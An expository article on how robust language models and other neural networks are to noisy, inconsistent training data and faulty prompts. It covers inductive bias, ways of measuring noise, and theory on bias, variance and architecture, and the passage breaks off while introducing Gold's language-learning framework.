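# Robustness of language models to noisy and inconsistent training data and prompts

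## What inductive bias, noise and inconsistency mean

Neural language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Those collections contain spelling mistakes, false claims, wrong answers and documents that contradict each other, and the prompts people type into the models have faults too. A model is robust to such faults if it performs about as well with them as without them. Robustness depends partly on the model's assumptions about its data.

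Suppose a learner hears twenty sentences of an unfamiliar language, each with a noun and an adjective. The adjective follows the noun in sixteen sentences and precedes it in four. Perhaps the language has a rule that adjectives follow nouns, and the speaker slipped four times. Perhaps there is no rule, and speakers just use one order more often. The four adjectives might also be irregular, so that the learner has to memorise them, or the four sentences might share some property, such as a colour word, that triggers the other order. All of these explanations fit the twenty sentences, so what the learner concludes depends on what it was inclined to conclude beforehand.

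Psychologists have studied how people learn from inconsistent input. *With or Without a System* describes an experiment in which participants learn a miniature system of gestures that occur in several orders, one more common than the others. Earlier work had found that learners tend to reduce such variation, especially when they already prefer the majority order. According to *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, six-year-olds in one set of experiments tended to drop all variants but one, while adults more often reproduced the mixture they had heard.

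### Bias, its strength and its fit

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* (1996) defines bias more broadly, as every factor other than the data that influences which hypothesis the learner selects. Every learner needs some bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Learners can guess differently without misreading the evidence. One thinks of the number line and guesses "3,4 -> 5", while another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the original.

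A bias has a strength, which Turney proposes to measure by the number of training examples needed to overcome it. The twenty sentences can make this exact. Let the rule hypothesis be that the adjective goes last and speakers slip one time in twenty, and let the no-rule hypothesis be that speakers put it last 80% of the time. The probability of the observed sequence is

- with the rule: $0.95^{16} \times 0.05^{4} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-6}$
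- without it: $0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$

so the sentences favour "no rule" by about 16 to 1. A learner that started out at 20 to 1 for the rule still (just) believes in it. If twenty more sentences arrive in the same proportions, the evidence against the rule grows to about 268 to 1 and this learner gives it up. A learner that started at 1,000 to 1 holds out past forty sentences and gives way by the sixtieth. Its bias is stronger.

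A strong bias can be right or wrong. The stubborn learner was right if the speaker was slipping, but it wasted forty sentences if the language allows both orders. Turney distinguishes a bias's strength from its correctness, meaning whether it lets the learner reach the true concept, and remarks that an incorrect bias should be weak. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the same point about network designs, whose inductive biases help or hurt depending on what the network has to learn.

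### Flexibility is something else

A learner's flexibility is the range of patterns it can represent. Limited flexibility is a source of bias, because it rules out most patterns in advance, but a learner that can represent nearly any pattern can still strongly favour some over others.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how with a curve-fitting example. Take a polynomial with many terms, $f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$, and choose its coefficients to minimise

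$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j} \gamma^{j} w_j^{2}, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The penalty grows with the order $j$, so it falls most heavily on the high-order terms that produce wiggles. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit comes out straight, although the polynomial could have bent through any set of points. If the data really are wiggly, the better fit outweighs the penalty. Wilson compared a polynomial of order 15 that had this penalty with an unpenalised one and with a plain quadratic, on problems of varying size and complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed both in every case. He calls such a preference a soft bias, in contrast to a restriction that rules patterns out.

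Neural networks also have preferences of this kind. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave simple networks random weights and, without training them, measured how complex a function each one computed. With the most common type of artificial neuron, virtually every network computed a simple function, even though networks of this design can represent very complex ones. Adding neurons to a layer increased what the network could represent but did not change the preference. This is hard to reconcile with Turney's older rule of thumb that a network's bias weakens in proportion to its number of weights. The experiment also suggests one origin for simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when several fit the data. The tendency isn't universal, since Teney and colleagues could build networks that leaned towards complex functions by changing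 the type of neuron.

"Weak bias" and "flexible" mean different things, but people often confuse them because the usual neural network seems to fit both descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, separated the two by building a network with strong biases and flexible representations. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likens the biases of large networks in general to soft Bayesian priors, which are starting odds, like those of the learner above, that evidence can overturn.

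### What language models learn, and when

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next in a text. During training, the penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make this penalty slightly smaller next time. On the invented language, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives 80% to the common order and 20% to the rare one, so training favours reproducing the mixture, whether or not the rare order was a mistake.

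Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens in general text, using up to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective set, such as questions paired with answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program gives them scores, called rewards, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. Errors in this kind of training are wrong rewards. With in-context learning, the model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and its weights don't change.

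Pre-training also changes the inductive bias a model brings to fine-tuning. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured this with RoBERTa, an English language model that they pre-trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, alongside a public version trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fit either of two cues. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing", a grammatical cue, and also had "the" before "a", a surface cue. They then tested the model on sentences where the cues disagreed to see which one it had learned to use. Models with little pre-training used the surface cue even though they could represent the grammatical one, while the 30-billion-word model favoured the grammatical cue with some regularity. The researchers also replaced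 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that contradicted the surface cue. The fewer of these a model needed before it used the grammatical cue, the stronger its bias towards grammar, which is Turney's measure of strength applied to a neural network.

Three network designs recur in the evidence, and they differ in how they use earlier tokens. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a representation of every token in its input and computes how much weight to put on each one for each new prediction. This operation, called attention, lets it directly use a word from hundreds of tokens earlier. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Learned gates control what it keeps, overwrites and passes on, and it cannot recover anything they discard. State-space models also compress the past into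 a fixed-size memory, but they update it by a simpler, largely linear rule, which allows computers to process a whole training sequence in parallel.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that different model architectures can generalise differently from the same text. They also share some inductive biases. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) found that transformers and LSTMs both had more trouble with languages in which the last few symbols are little help in predicting the next one.

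### Kinds of corruption

Label noise pairs a correct input with a wrong label, as when a glowing film review is marked "negative". Feature noise damages the input but keeps the original label, as when typing errors garble the review but it is still marked "positive".

The distinction between label noise and feature noise is less clear in language modelling, because each token is first something to predict and then part of the input for predicting later tokens. For example, random token replacement might turn "the cat sat on the mat" into "the cat sat on the seventeen". If the altered text also serves as context, "seventeen" is label noise at its own position and feature noise for the tokens that follow. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) replaced some of the prediction targets with tokens drawn uniformly from the entire vocabulary.

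Whether errors follow a pattern is a separate question, and probably the more important one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) put both random and coherent errors into worked algebra problems. With a random error, a derivation that should end in $2x + 15$ ends in $2x + 11$, and nothing in the problem indicates that the error will occur or what form it will take. A coherent error follows the same false rule throughout, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$ in every problem that requires expanding brackets. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs in both ways. Random substitution replaced each name with an arbitrary name of the same type, while coherent substitution changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

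Label noise also comes in both sorts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, distinguish uniform noise, where the label is drawn at random; flipped noise, where the wrong label depends on the right one (for example, cats are labelled as dogs); and instance-dependent noise, where the wrong label depends on details of the input. The last two contain patterns that a model could learn, though a given model may not be able to learn all of them. In one of Krestnikov's corpora, a fixed formula determined each false answer from the sum of all the numbers in the problem, but no model he trained learned the formula, so for those models the errors were in effect random.

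Some errors also spread. *Shape of Thought* (2025) draws on earlier work that distinguishes a single miscalculation in a chain of reasoning from a logical error that corrupts every later step.

Data are inconsistent when the same question or form receives different answers, as when two encyclopaedias give different birth years for the same composer. Most of Krestnikov's algebra corpora are inconsistent by design, since each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Data can also be inconsistent without containing any errors, as in the invented language if its speakers really do use both orders.

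Faults in a prompt reach the model after training. Some text is irrelevant, like a sentence about the shopkeeper's age in a problem about the price of apples. Other text conflicts with what the model learned in training or with another part of the prompt, as when a document says that Lyon is the capital of France and the prompt then asks for the French capital. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The faulty text can also be reasoning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) tests whether a model continues or corrects a flawed line of reasoning placed after a mathematics problem.

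### Three positions

One view is that weak bias makes a model easy to mislead. A learner without firm expectations has no grounds for dismissing an odd example, so it adjusts to the four deviant sentences as readily as to the sixteen regular ones. Turney argues from the statistical trade-off between bias and variance that strong bias makes a learner less sensitive to noise. Anyone who also thinks neural networks are weakly biased will expect them to learn errors along with everything else.

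The opposing view is that a flexible model with enough data averages errors out. Training adds up small adjustments from very many examples. Correct examples push the weights in a common direction, whereas random errors push in different directions and largely cancel, provided they are unrelated to each other. Peng and Jin similarly argue that a large enough volume of correct signal can dominate the noise. They also calculate that if there are $n$ possible labels and a wrong one is a random pick from the other $n-1$, the labels remain informative until the error rate reaches $(n-1)/n$. With ten labels that is 90%, the point at which the right label is no more common than any particular wrong one.

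The remaining view is that robustness depends mainly on whether the bias suits the target better than it suits the error, and less on the strength of the bias or the quantity of data. Li and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about architecture. They call a network well aligned with a function if each of its parts can learn a part of the function from few examples, and they expect a network to withstand noisy labels when it is better aligned with the true function than with the noise. The same network could then be robust on one task but not on another.

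The positions lead to different predictions if the twenty sentences become twenty thousand, still with one in five out of order. If the exceptions are scattered at random, the weak-bias position implies that a flexible learner should keep fitting them, sentence by sentence if need be, while the averaging position implies that it should settle on the majority order as its best guess. If all four thousand exceptions instead occur because the speaker wrongly believes colour adjectives go first, averaging no longer helps, because the errors all follow the same pattern. Under the fit position, the outcome depends on how easily the learner can tell colour words from other adjectives, and a learner that can't do so would treat these exceptions like random ones.

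## How robustness to noise is measured

A claim such as "the model tolerates 50% noise" depends on how the experimenters counted the noise, what they kept constant when they added it, which data they tested on and which score they used. Different choices can make the same model look robust or fragile.

### How much noise

Some papers report the ratio $r$ of bad items to good ones. Others report the error rate $e$, the share of all items that are bad. With $r$ bad items for every good one there are $1+r$ items altogether, so

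$$e = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

Peng and Jin's heaviest noise level, "100% additional incorrect data", adds as much incorrect data as there is correct data ($r = 1$), so the error rate is 50%, not 100%. A ratio of 0.5 gives an error rate of 33%, and a ratio of 0.1 gives 9%.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an item. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, count a text sample as noisy if they replaced half of its tokens with random ones, so when half of their samples are noisy, only about a quarter of the tokens are wrong. Similarly, if a researcher redraws half of a set of yes/no labels at random, half of the redrawn labels are still correct, so the true error rate is 25%. Peng and Jin avoided this in their image experiments by drawing replacements only from the wrong classes.

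### Extra noise or missing data

Peng and Jin ran some of their experiments in two ways. In one, they trained the model for $1+r$ times as long, where $r$ is the ratio of noisy to clean examples, so that it saw as many clean examples as the baseline did. In the other, they fixed the training budget, so noise replaced some of the clean data. At $r = 1$, a model trained on the fixed budget sees only half as many clean examples as the baseline, so if it does worse, the cause could be the noise or the missing data.

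Whether the amount of clean data or the total budget is held constant can reverse a result. Peng and Jin trained an image classifier on ImageNet-1000, which has 1.28 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes, and it reached 73.8% accuracy without noise. At $r = 1$, accuracy rose to 74.8% with constant clean data but fell to 71.1% on the fixed budget. Peng and Jin attribute the rise to extra training, since the noisy model was trained for 600 passes through the data and the baseline for 300. Holding the clean data constant therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise either, unless the experimenters also train a clean model for 600 passes.

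Other training settings can change along with the noise. When Peng and Jin trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, training at $r = 1$ failed to converge until they made the batch (the set of examples averaged over for each weight update) twelve times larger. The tolerance they measured therefore applies to the model trained with the larger batch.

### Loss and perplexity

The most common score for a language model is its held-out loss, the training penalty averaged over text the model did not see in training. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error rate. A perplexity of $k$ means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among $k$ equally likely tokens.

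The two can give very different impressions. In Peng and Jin's GPT-2 experiment with constant clean data, a 50% error rate raised the loss on clean text from 2.87 to 3.59 nats. That is an increase of 25%. In perplexity it is

$$e^{2.87} \approx 17.6 \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{3.59} \approx 36.2,$$

which is more than double. The difference in nats is the safest figure to compare, because a rise of 0.72 nats multiplies perplexity by about 2.05 wherever it starts, while the percentage depends on the baseline. For example, Peng and Jin report that flawed target texts raised the loss of a translation model by 31.5% and that of a summarisation model by only 17.9%. In nats the rises were 0.80 and 0.61. The gap looks wider in percentages because the summarisation model started from a higher loss.

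Doubled perplexity may reflect very little damage to a model's grasp of the language. If a model has learned clean text as well as the baseline, but has also learned that half of its training targets are random tokens, it can keep its training loss low by halving the probability of every normal continuation and spreading the other half over the whole vocabulary. This raises its loss on clean text by at most $-\ln(1-0.5) \approx 0.69$ nats. The measured rise was 0.72 nats, so this adjustment could account for nearly all of it.

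### Clean or noisy test data

The same model scores far worse if the test data contain the noise. In Peng and Jin's fixed-budget run at $r = 1$, GPT-2 had a loss of 3.65 on clean text and 7.60 on its noisy training data. Most of that gap is unavoidable. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a token picked uniformly at random adds a loss of about $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats even if the model correctly predicts that the token will be random. Loss on noisy data thus mostly reflects the amount of noise. Loss on clean text better measures what the model learned about the language, although a surprisingly low loss on random errors from the training set would be evidence of memorisation.

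Even on clean text, the result depends on how the noise was arranged in training. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size on the same collection of web text as Peng and Jin, but added whole sequences of gibberish. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. In Peng and Jin's nearest fixed-budget condition, with 23% of targets wrong, it rose by about 10%. The results probably differ because a model can recognise a run of gibberish from the tokens before it, and so doesn't have to assign extra probability to random tokens in ordinary text. Peng and Jin scattered their wrong targets through normal sentences, where the preceding tokens don't indicate which targets are wrong.

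The measured effect of noise also depends on which clean text is used for testing. Ru and colleagues found that models trained with noise did slightly worse than a model trained without it on held-out text from the training collection, but better on text from Wikipedia and arXiv, an archive of scientific papers.

### Accuracy and extra data

Most people who use a language model care about how well it performs tasks, which loss only imperfectly predicts. Ru and colleagues also trained a model on noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, which made the noise easier to learn. This model had a lower loss on clean text than one trained with the same proportion (5%) of ordinary random noise. They then trained linear classifiers on both models' internal representations and tested them on four text classification tasks. The model with the lower loss averaged 69.8% accuracy and the other 71.1%.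 With a small neural network as the classifier, the averages were 71.1% and 70.9%, so this is weak evidence that the noise had damaged the model. The results do show that a task score depends on the method used to read answers out of the model.

Researchers often report the drop in accuracy from a clean baseline, either in percentage points or as a fraction of the baseline. These two measures can rank the same results differently. Peng and Jin trained image generators to draw a requested class, then used a separate classifier to check whether each picture matched the request. At $r = 1$, the match rate fell from 94.1% to 40.6% with ten classes and from 65.2% to 17.0% with a hundred. The ten-class generator lost more percentage points (53.5 against 48.2), but the hundred-class generator lost a larger share of its baseline accuracy (74% against 57%).

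Another option is to ask how much more data a model needs to make up for the noise. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on up to 10 billion tokens at seven noise levels and fitted a formula to the results. In the formula, the part of the loss that depends on data is

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $Q$ is the share of samples that are clean, and $B$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. To keep this term the same when $Q$ falls below 1, $D$ has to grow by a factor of $Q^{-\gamma/\beta}$. With half the samples corrupted, the fitted values give a factor of about 2.0 for language modelling and 1.6 for translation.

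A factor of 2.0 means that the noisy corpus must be twice as large as the clean one to match it. It then contains the same number of clean samples, so the corrupted half adds roughly nothing. In translation, the corrupted half still helped somewhat. The formula raises $D$ to the power $\beta$, so the effective amount of data is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$. For language modelling, $\gamma/\beta$ is almost exactly 1, so the effective amount shrinks almost in proportion to quality. On this measure, noise neither helped the language models nor misled them much. Because $\gamma$ is below 1 (about 0.4 for language modelling), Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount shrinks more slowly than quality, but this leaves out $\beta$.

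### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

When a model has been trained on inconsistent data, researchers usually test it by comparing answers in pairs and counting how often it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased whenever an error can take several forms.

Suppose half of the answers in the training text are correct and the other half are split evenly among $N$ different errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one $0.5/N$. With $N = 10$, each pairwise comparison is between 0.5 and 0.05, so the model gets a perfect score even though it doesn't favor correct answers beyond their frequency in the training text. If it sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would be wrong half the time.

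With $N = 1$ the two answers tie at 0.5 and the bias disappears. The bias therefore distorts comparisons between random errors, which take many forms, and a coherent error, which takes one. Even if the model copies frequencies in both cases, the pairwise test will make it look resistant to the random errors and vulnerable to the coherent one.

Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers:

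$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

For the copying model this is $0.5/(0.5 + 10 \times 0.05) = 0.5$. The number of errors cancels out, since $N \times 0.5/N$ is always 0.5. The difference is large in practice. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% while the share stayed at 48%.

The neutral value falls if the training text has more wrong answers than right ones. With $K$ wrong answers for each right one, the copying model scores $1/(K+1)$. If $K$ is 4, the neutral value is 20%, so a share of 30% would be evidence of a preference for the correct answer.

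Computing the share requires listing every possible error, which is feasible for algebra mistakes generated by a program but rarely for natural text. The share also depends on answer length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which favors shorter wrong answers, so Krestnikov repeats the calculation on problems where all the answers are equally long. Small models also give some probability to errors they have never seen, so a low share in a small model may just mean that it can't do the arithmetic. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false rule, the share was 99.7% for the model with 86 million weights but 64.1% for one with 3.5 million.

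### What averages hide

Damage from noise doesn't always grow steadily. Peng and Jin trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with two kinds of wrong label. Random errors could change a label to any of the nine wrong classes, while coherent errors always changed it to the next class on the list.

| Bad labels per good label ($r$) | Error rate ($e$) | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with coherent errors |
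|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

An experiment that stopped at $r = 0.5$ would have shown almost no difference between random and coherent errors. At $r = 1$, the coherent wrong label is as common as the right one, and accuracy collapses. Random errors at the same rate are spread over nine labels, so the right label is still by far the most common. Accuracy with coherent errors averages 78.5% over the four noisy conditions, but this average doesn't describe any of them well.

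Results also vary from one training run to the next, because each run's random choices, such as the initial weights, depend on a number called the seed. Peng and Jin used the same network and settings for both kinds of error, but their two clean baselines on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, were 79.0% and 75.5%. A drop of two or three points in a single noisy run is therefore weak evidence that the noise did any harm.

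When models are tested with prompts, the wording of the prompt also affects the results. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out a rule from ten examples and write it as a short program. On one simple cipher, making one of the ten examples wrong cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 26 points when the prompt asked for the rule directly, but by only 4 points when it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

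An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. Li and colleagues measure these with a consistency score. For $m$ problems, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model solves problem $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\left[s_i^{\text{clean}} = s_i^{\text{noisy}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two results match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 65 of 100 problems about another cipher with clean examples and 65 with one wrong example in ten. Accuracy alone suggests that the noise had no effect. But only 50 problems were solved both times. The model lost 15 and gained 15 others, and with 20 failures in both conditions its consistency was 70%.

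Two failures count as consistent, so a model that never solves anything gets a consistency score of 100%. The fraction of solved problems that stay solved is often more informative, and here it was 50 out of 65, or 77%. Two unrelated sets of results, each 65% correct, would match on about 55% of problems by chance. These models also usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change even if the prompt stayed the same. Running the clean prompts twice would show how many of the 30 changes were due to the noise.

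## What theory says about bias and noise

The claim that weakly constrained learners are easy to mislead has its clearest support in statistics. Suppose a researcher takes $n$ measurements, each equal to a true value plus independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher then fits a formula with $p$ adjustable parameters by least squares, which makes the total squared gap between the formula and the data as small as possible. The noise can vary in $n$ independent directions, one per measurement, but the formula can bend in only $p$ of them. It absorbs $p\sigma^2$ of the total noise, so the average error per measurement from this source is

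$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}.$$

Variance here means how much the predictions would change if the researcher collected the data again. A formula that can't match the truth also has a misfit, an error that remains after averaging its predictions over many data sets.

With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, noise adds 0.05 to the expected squared error of a formula with five parameters and 0.5 to that of a formula with fifty. If the larger formula can match the truth exactly, the smaller one is more accurate only if its misfit adds less than 0.45. With 1,000 measurements that margin shrinks to 0.045, so a restriction that helps when data is scarce may hurt when there is more. This trade-off is behind Turney's claim that strong bias makes a learner less sensitive to noise.

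Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, drew 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted each sample with a straight line, a quadratic and a polynomial of degree 8. The straight lines varied little but missed the curve. The degree-8 polynomials were close to the curve on average but varied widely from sample to sample. With 100 points per sample, their variance was about the same as that of the quadratics. Statisticians call the straight lines' misfit "bias", but Griffiths points out that this kind of bias depends on the truth and inductive bias doesn't. A learner that always draws straight lines has the same inductive bias whether the truth is straight or curved.

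The variance formula only covers errors that average out to zero. If a random fifth of the labels are 5 units too high, the fitted predictions will be about 1 unit too high everywhere, and more data will not correct this. Simplifying the model doesn't help either, because even a very simple model can shift all its predictions upwards.

### Fitting the noise without much harm

A formula with as many parameters as measurements can pass through every point, noise included. With more parameters, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the predictions depend on which one the training method finds. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the standard method reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

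Suppose the model has 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1. One strong feature, with a typical size of 1, determines the true answer. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a typical size of 0.01, that are unrelated to the answer and to each other. The model captures the trend with the strong feature because this takes the least weight. It then fits the leftover noise with tiny adjustments spread over the weak features. On a new input the weak features take new random values, so the adjustments largely cancel. With $D$ weak features, they add an expected squared error of roughly

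$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{D} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01.$$

The model has memorised all of the noise, but its predictions are only slightly worse. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

Benign overfitting works only if the weak features greatly outnumber the examples. With 200 weak features, the added error would be about 1, as large as the noise itself. These features must also be weak in combination. If each were ten times larger, the model would fit about half of the real trend with irrelevant features and lose that half on new inputs. Even when both conditions hold, errors that depend on the strong feature do harm because they change its weight. Benign overfitting is therefore another example of a very flexible model with a helpful preference, like Wilson's penalised polynomial.

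Overfitting to noisy labels can make deep networks less accurate. In a study of architecture and noisy labels, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 until it fitted nearly all of its training labels. Its accuracy on clean test images was 95.0% when trained on correct labels, 84.4% with 20% of the labels redrawn at random, and 58.5% with half redrawn.

### Rules, exceptions and lookup tables

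Description length gives another way to compare a rule with memorisation. The learner adds the bits needed to state a hypothesis to the bits needed to state the data given that hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total. An event with probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so this is the earlier odds calculation in different units. For example, a rule that takes 3 bits to state has a starting probability of 1/8.

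Take twenty yes/no items, of which a rule gets sixteen right. Under "the rule plus 20% noise", the answers cost

$$16 \times (-\log_2 0.8) + 4 \times (-\log_2 0.2) \approx 14.4 \text{ bits},$$

and with 3 bits for the rule the total is 17.4. A lookup table that simply lists the answers costs one bit per item, or 20 bits, so the rule wins. The table below repeats the calculation for more exceptions and more items, setting the noise rate to the share of exceptions each time.

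| Items | Exceptions | Rule plus noise | Lookup table | Lookup table at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 17.4 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | 6 | 20.6 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 30 | 91.1 bits | 100 bits | 50 bits |

With six exceptions in twenty items, the lookup table gives a slightly shorter description than the rule. With a hundred items and the same 30% exception rate, the rule's description is shorter again, because the rule saves about 0.12 bits per item, which offsets the bits needed to state it after 26 items. More data can thus make a learner favor a rule even though the data are no cleaner.

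The last column describes a learner with a weak bias towards rules, represented by counting only half a bit for each memorised answer. (No real code could store arbitrary yes/no answers that compactly.) This learner memorises in all three cases, and at a 30% exception rate, more data won't change that. It would adopt the rule only if exceptions made up less than about 11% of the items and there were enough items to offset the bits needed to state the rule.

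The result is different when the exceptions follow a pattern. Suppose all four involve colour words and a second rule that covers them costs 5 bits. The two rules together describe all twenty answers in 8 bits, compared with 17.4 bits for one rule plus noise. A learner that prefers short descriptions therefore tends to ignore scattered errors but learn errors that follow a pattern.

A strong bias can also be brittle. If a rule allows no noise, an exception has probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to encode. A learner that starts out favouring such a rule by a million to one must therefore abandon it after a single exception. Allowing too little noise causes a similar problem. With an allowance of 1%, each exception takes 6.6 bits, which raises the total for the first case to 29.8 bits, more than the total for the lookup table.

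### When the architecture suits the error

In a neural network, the architecture helps determine which rules are cheap. Li and colleagues measure this by counting examples. They divide a network $\mathcal{N}$ into modules $\mathcal{N}_1, \dots, \mathcal{N}_n$ and the function $f$ that it should learn into matching steps $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Then

$$\text{Alignment}(\mathcal{N}, f, \epsilon, \delta) = \max_j \mathcal{M}(f_j, \mathcal{N}_j, \epsilon, \delta),$$

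where $\mathcal{M}$ is the number of examples that module $j$ needs to learn step $j$ to within an error of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The hardest step sets the score, and a lower score means better alignment.

They measure robustness by what the network still represents after training on noisy labels. They take a module's output $h(x)$ for each input $x$, fit a linear model $L$ to it with a small set of clean labels, and compute

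$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x), L(h(x))\big)\right],$$

the average loss $\ell$ on new inputs. They call $P$ the predictive power, although a lower number is better here too. A network can score well on this measure while its own answers are mostly wrong.

They prove their hypothesis that alignment with the target makes a network more robust for a special case, in which right and wrong labels depend on the same features. The right label is $f_r(h(x))$, with $f_r$ linear, and the wrong one is $g_r(h(x))$. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" roughly fits this case, because predicting the swapped labels still requires recognising the animals. They show that if the network can learn the target from $M$ clean examples, then some way of training it on $M$ partly mislabelled examples gives a module whose predictive power is within $\epsilon$, again with probability $1-\delta$.

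The proof assumes that small changes to the inputs cause only small changes in what the network learns, that the loss is squared error, and that there are more clean examples than the module has outputs. It also assumes that the modules learn one at a time, each with its own correct intermediate target. This last assumption matters most, because if the modules that extract the features receive $h(x)$ as their target, the wrong labels never reach them. In ordinary training, errors in the final labels affect every module.

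Experiments with ordinary training still gave some results like those the theorem predicts. Li and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to the next class on the list and trained a classifier with DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing. The classifier's accuracy was 0.2% because it had learned the shifted labels. A linear model fitted to its internal representations with 50 clean labels per class reached 76.1%, close to the 77.1% of a network trained on clean data. Li and colleagues also found that swapped labels often damaged the representations less than random ones at the same noise rate, because a swapped label still carries information about the right one.

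Their most controlled tests used graph neural networks, which process sets of nodes joined by links. In one task, the network had to find the largest number of links at any node. A "max-sum" network suits this task because it sums over each node's neighbours and then takes the maximum. When the researchers added noise with an average of 10 to the labels, the network's own answers were far off. But a linear model trained on its representations with clean labels had an error below 5%, compared with 12.7% for an untrained network and 0.4% for one trained on clean labels.

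In another task, the correct answer was the largest number stored at any node, but the wrong labels gave the largest number of links at any node. The max-sum network suits these wrong labels better than the right ones. Li and colleagues compared it with two networks that suit the right ones, "max-max" and DeepSet. DeepSet ignores links, so it can't learn the error. All three networks gave poor answers at high noise rates. Fitting a linear model with clean labels cut the error about tenfold for DeepSet and a thousandfold for max-max, but hardly at all for max-sum. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment with the noise makes a network less robust.

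That comparison has some weaknesses. The max-sum network was also the worst of the three when trained on clean labels, with an error of 3% compared with 0.01% for max-max, so it may have failed partly because it fits the task poorly. DeepSet's representations were almost perfectly predictive before any training, so its good result comes mostly from its design.

An image experiment separates the two kinds of fit more clearly. Li and colleagues coloured one pixel pink in each CIFAR-10 picture and used its position as the correct label. They then replaced some of these labels with wrong ones based on what the picture showed. With enough clean examples, both a plain fully connected network and a convolutional network, which is designed to detect local visual patterns, could learn the pixel task perfectly. With half of the labels replaced, the plain network scored 90.5% and the convolutional one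 68.1%. With three quarters replaced, they scored 60.2% and 27.0%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, the convolutional network scored 80.9% and the plain one 51.8%, although the convolutional network is also better at recognising pictures.

None of these networks is a language model, and there is no agreed way to divide text prediction into steps. If the whole task counts as a single step, alignment is just the number of examples the network needs to learn it. The hypothesis then means only that networks withstand noise better on tasks they learn quickly.

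### Learning a language from contaminated examples

Another branch of theory studies learning from strings of symbols and assumes nothing about neural networks. The learner is given a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings in any order. In 1967 Gold asked under what conditions the learner could eventually name the language and never change its answer.

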